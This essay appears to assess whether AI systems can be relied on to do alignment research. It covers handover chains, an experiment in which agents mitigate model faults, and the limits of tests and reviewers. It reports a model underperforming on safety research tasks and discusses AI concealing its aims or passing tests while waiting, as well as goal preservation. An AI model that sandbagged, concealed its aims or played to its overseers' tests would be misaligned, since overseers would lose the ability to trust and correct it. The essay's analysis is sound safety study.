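Some optimists expect AI to align more advanced AI. In 2023 OpenAI's alignment team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Jan Leike led that team with Ilya Sutskever and now leads alignment research at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote in January 2026 that AI was getting close to this goal and that Claude was already writing almost all of the research code.

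*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes how a handover might work. Developers would first train AI agents they could trust with research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. Those agents would build a system trustworthy on 24-month tasks, and so on, so each generation would have to align only a slightly more capable one. The post quotes the book's objection that a merely human-level AI could not solve the problem, and an AI smart enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust. It replies that thousands of trustworthy agents working together might be enough.

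This plan allows for fallible agents, but it needs their errors to shrink or be corrected along the way. If each handover had an independent 2% chance of an undetected failure, and nobody repaired the failures later, there would be about a 33% chance of at least one failure across 20 handovers.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows what AI can already do when its work can be checked well. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, hallucination and excessive agreement with users. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a test the agents did not know about.

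Twenty-eight human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Sonnet 5 brought the early version of Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% on a behavioural audit in about 60 hours. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

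The tests measured the results, so nobody had to rely on the agents' own reports. But the tests covered only ten known faults, and a model could improve on all of them and still have a dangerous fault that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

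Bowkis and colleagues focus on work that has no such test, especially the overall judgement that a new AI is safe to release. They argue that AIs doing the research could get this judgement badly wrong even if none of them was scheming. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.

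Many studies can also share the same error. Suppose ten independent studies each have a 50% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that the studies share a false assumption that would make every one of them miss it, the total rises to about 5%. Reading each study carefully might not reveal the problem. AI researchers that share the same weights and training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

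The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, and hopes to use it to make other alignment research safer to automate. Formal methods are limited here, as in proposals for guaranteed safe AI, because a proof covers only what somebody has managed to specify. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that research to make AI more capable is easier to test, because companies can see whether revenue or chip production rises and try again if it does not. People who wrongly conclude that an AI is safe might not get a second attempt.

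Relying on AI for alignment research requires tests that the AI cannot see or alter, reviewers who do not share its blind spots, and a way to recover if the conclusion is wrong. It also requires the AI to do its best. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. Checking finished work can show that an answer is wrong, but is much less likely to reveal a better idea that the AI never offered.

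### Does unreliability only delay the danger?

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that hallucinations limit what AI can do. Designing a moon rocket takes long chains of reasoning with very few errors, which a system that makes things up will struggle to complete. They wrote in mid-2025 that such problems might hold AI back for years, or might be the last obstacle before it became far more powerful. In either case, they expected somebody to build more reliable systems eventually, partly because reliability is so profitable.

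Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction about reliability has held up so far, as falling hallucination rates and GPT-6 Astra's physics results show. But greater reliability does not by itself show that an AI will have harmful goals. Yudkowsky and Soares describe hallucination as both a limitation and a form of misalignment, so reducing it also brings a model somewhat closer to what users want. They reply that training for user satisfaction left models hallucinating and also made them flatter people.

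Other critics expect accidents rather than a coherent attempt to take over. Hägele and colleagues concluded this from the scattered errors in their hot mess study. The economics writer Nicholas Decker, whom Scott Alexander quotes in *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, thinks engineers will make AI safe as they made aircraft safe, by testing it, building in redundancy and fixing problems as they appear. Leike similarly says in Transformer's article that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

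Alexander objects by asking whether this method would work on Decker himself if he were enslaved in Hell by demons who were mostly less intelligent than he was. Decker would have every reason to pass the demons' tests and wait, whereas an aircraft doesn't perform better just because it is being inspected.

The critics are right that an AI can do serious damage by accident, and that people can learn from accidents they survive. But mistakes and harmful aims can occur together, as they did in Mythos 5's attack. A more reliable model might have been more likely to recognise that it should stop, or it might have been better at carrying out the attack.

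| Claim | Reliability it needs | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI will try to keep its goals as it improves itself | Enough foresight to see what different goals would lead to | Plausible for a fallible AI, though it may have reason not to build successors it cannot align |
| It will succeed in keeping them | Almost no unnoticed changes, or a way to reverse them | Unproven, but failure would not make the AI safe |
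| A misaligned AI will conceal its aims | Few enough slips that developers do not act on them in time | Perfect concealment is implausible, but imperfect concealment could be enough |
| A superintelligence will make no error that people could predict | No pattern of error that people can find, though it can still be wrong | Doubtful for every subject at once, and most warnings do not need it |
| An AI will carry out a badly worded goal to the letter | Exact pursuit of the wording | Weak for language models, but an AI may still disregard what people meant |
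| People can rely on AI for alignment research | Very few serious errors left after checking | Promising where tests measure success, unproven for overall judgements of safety |
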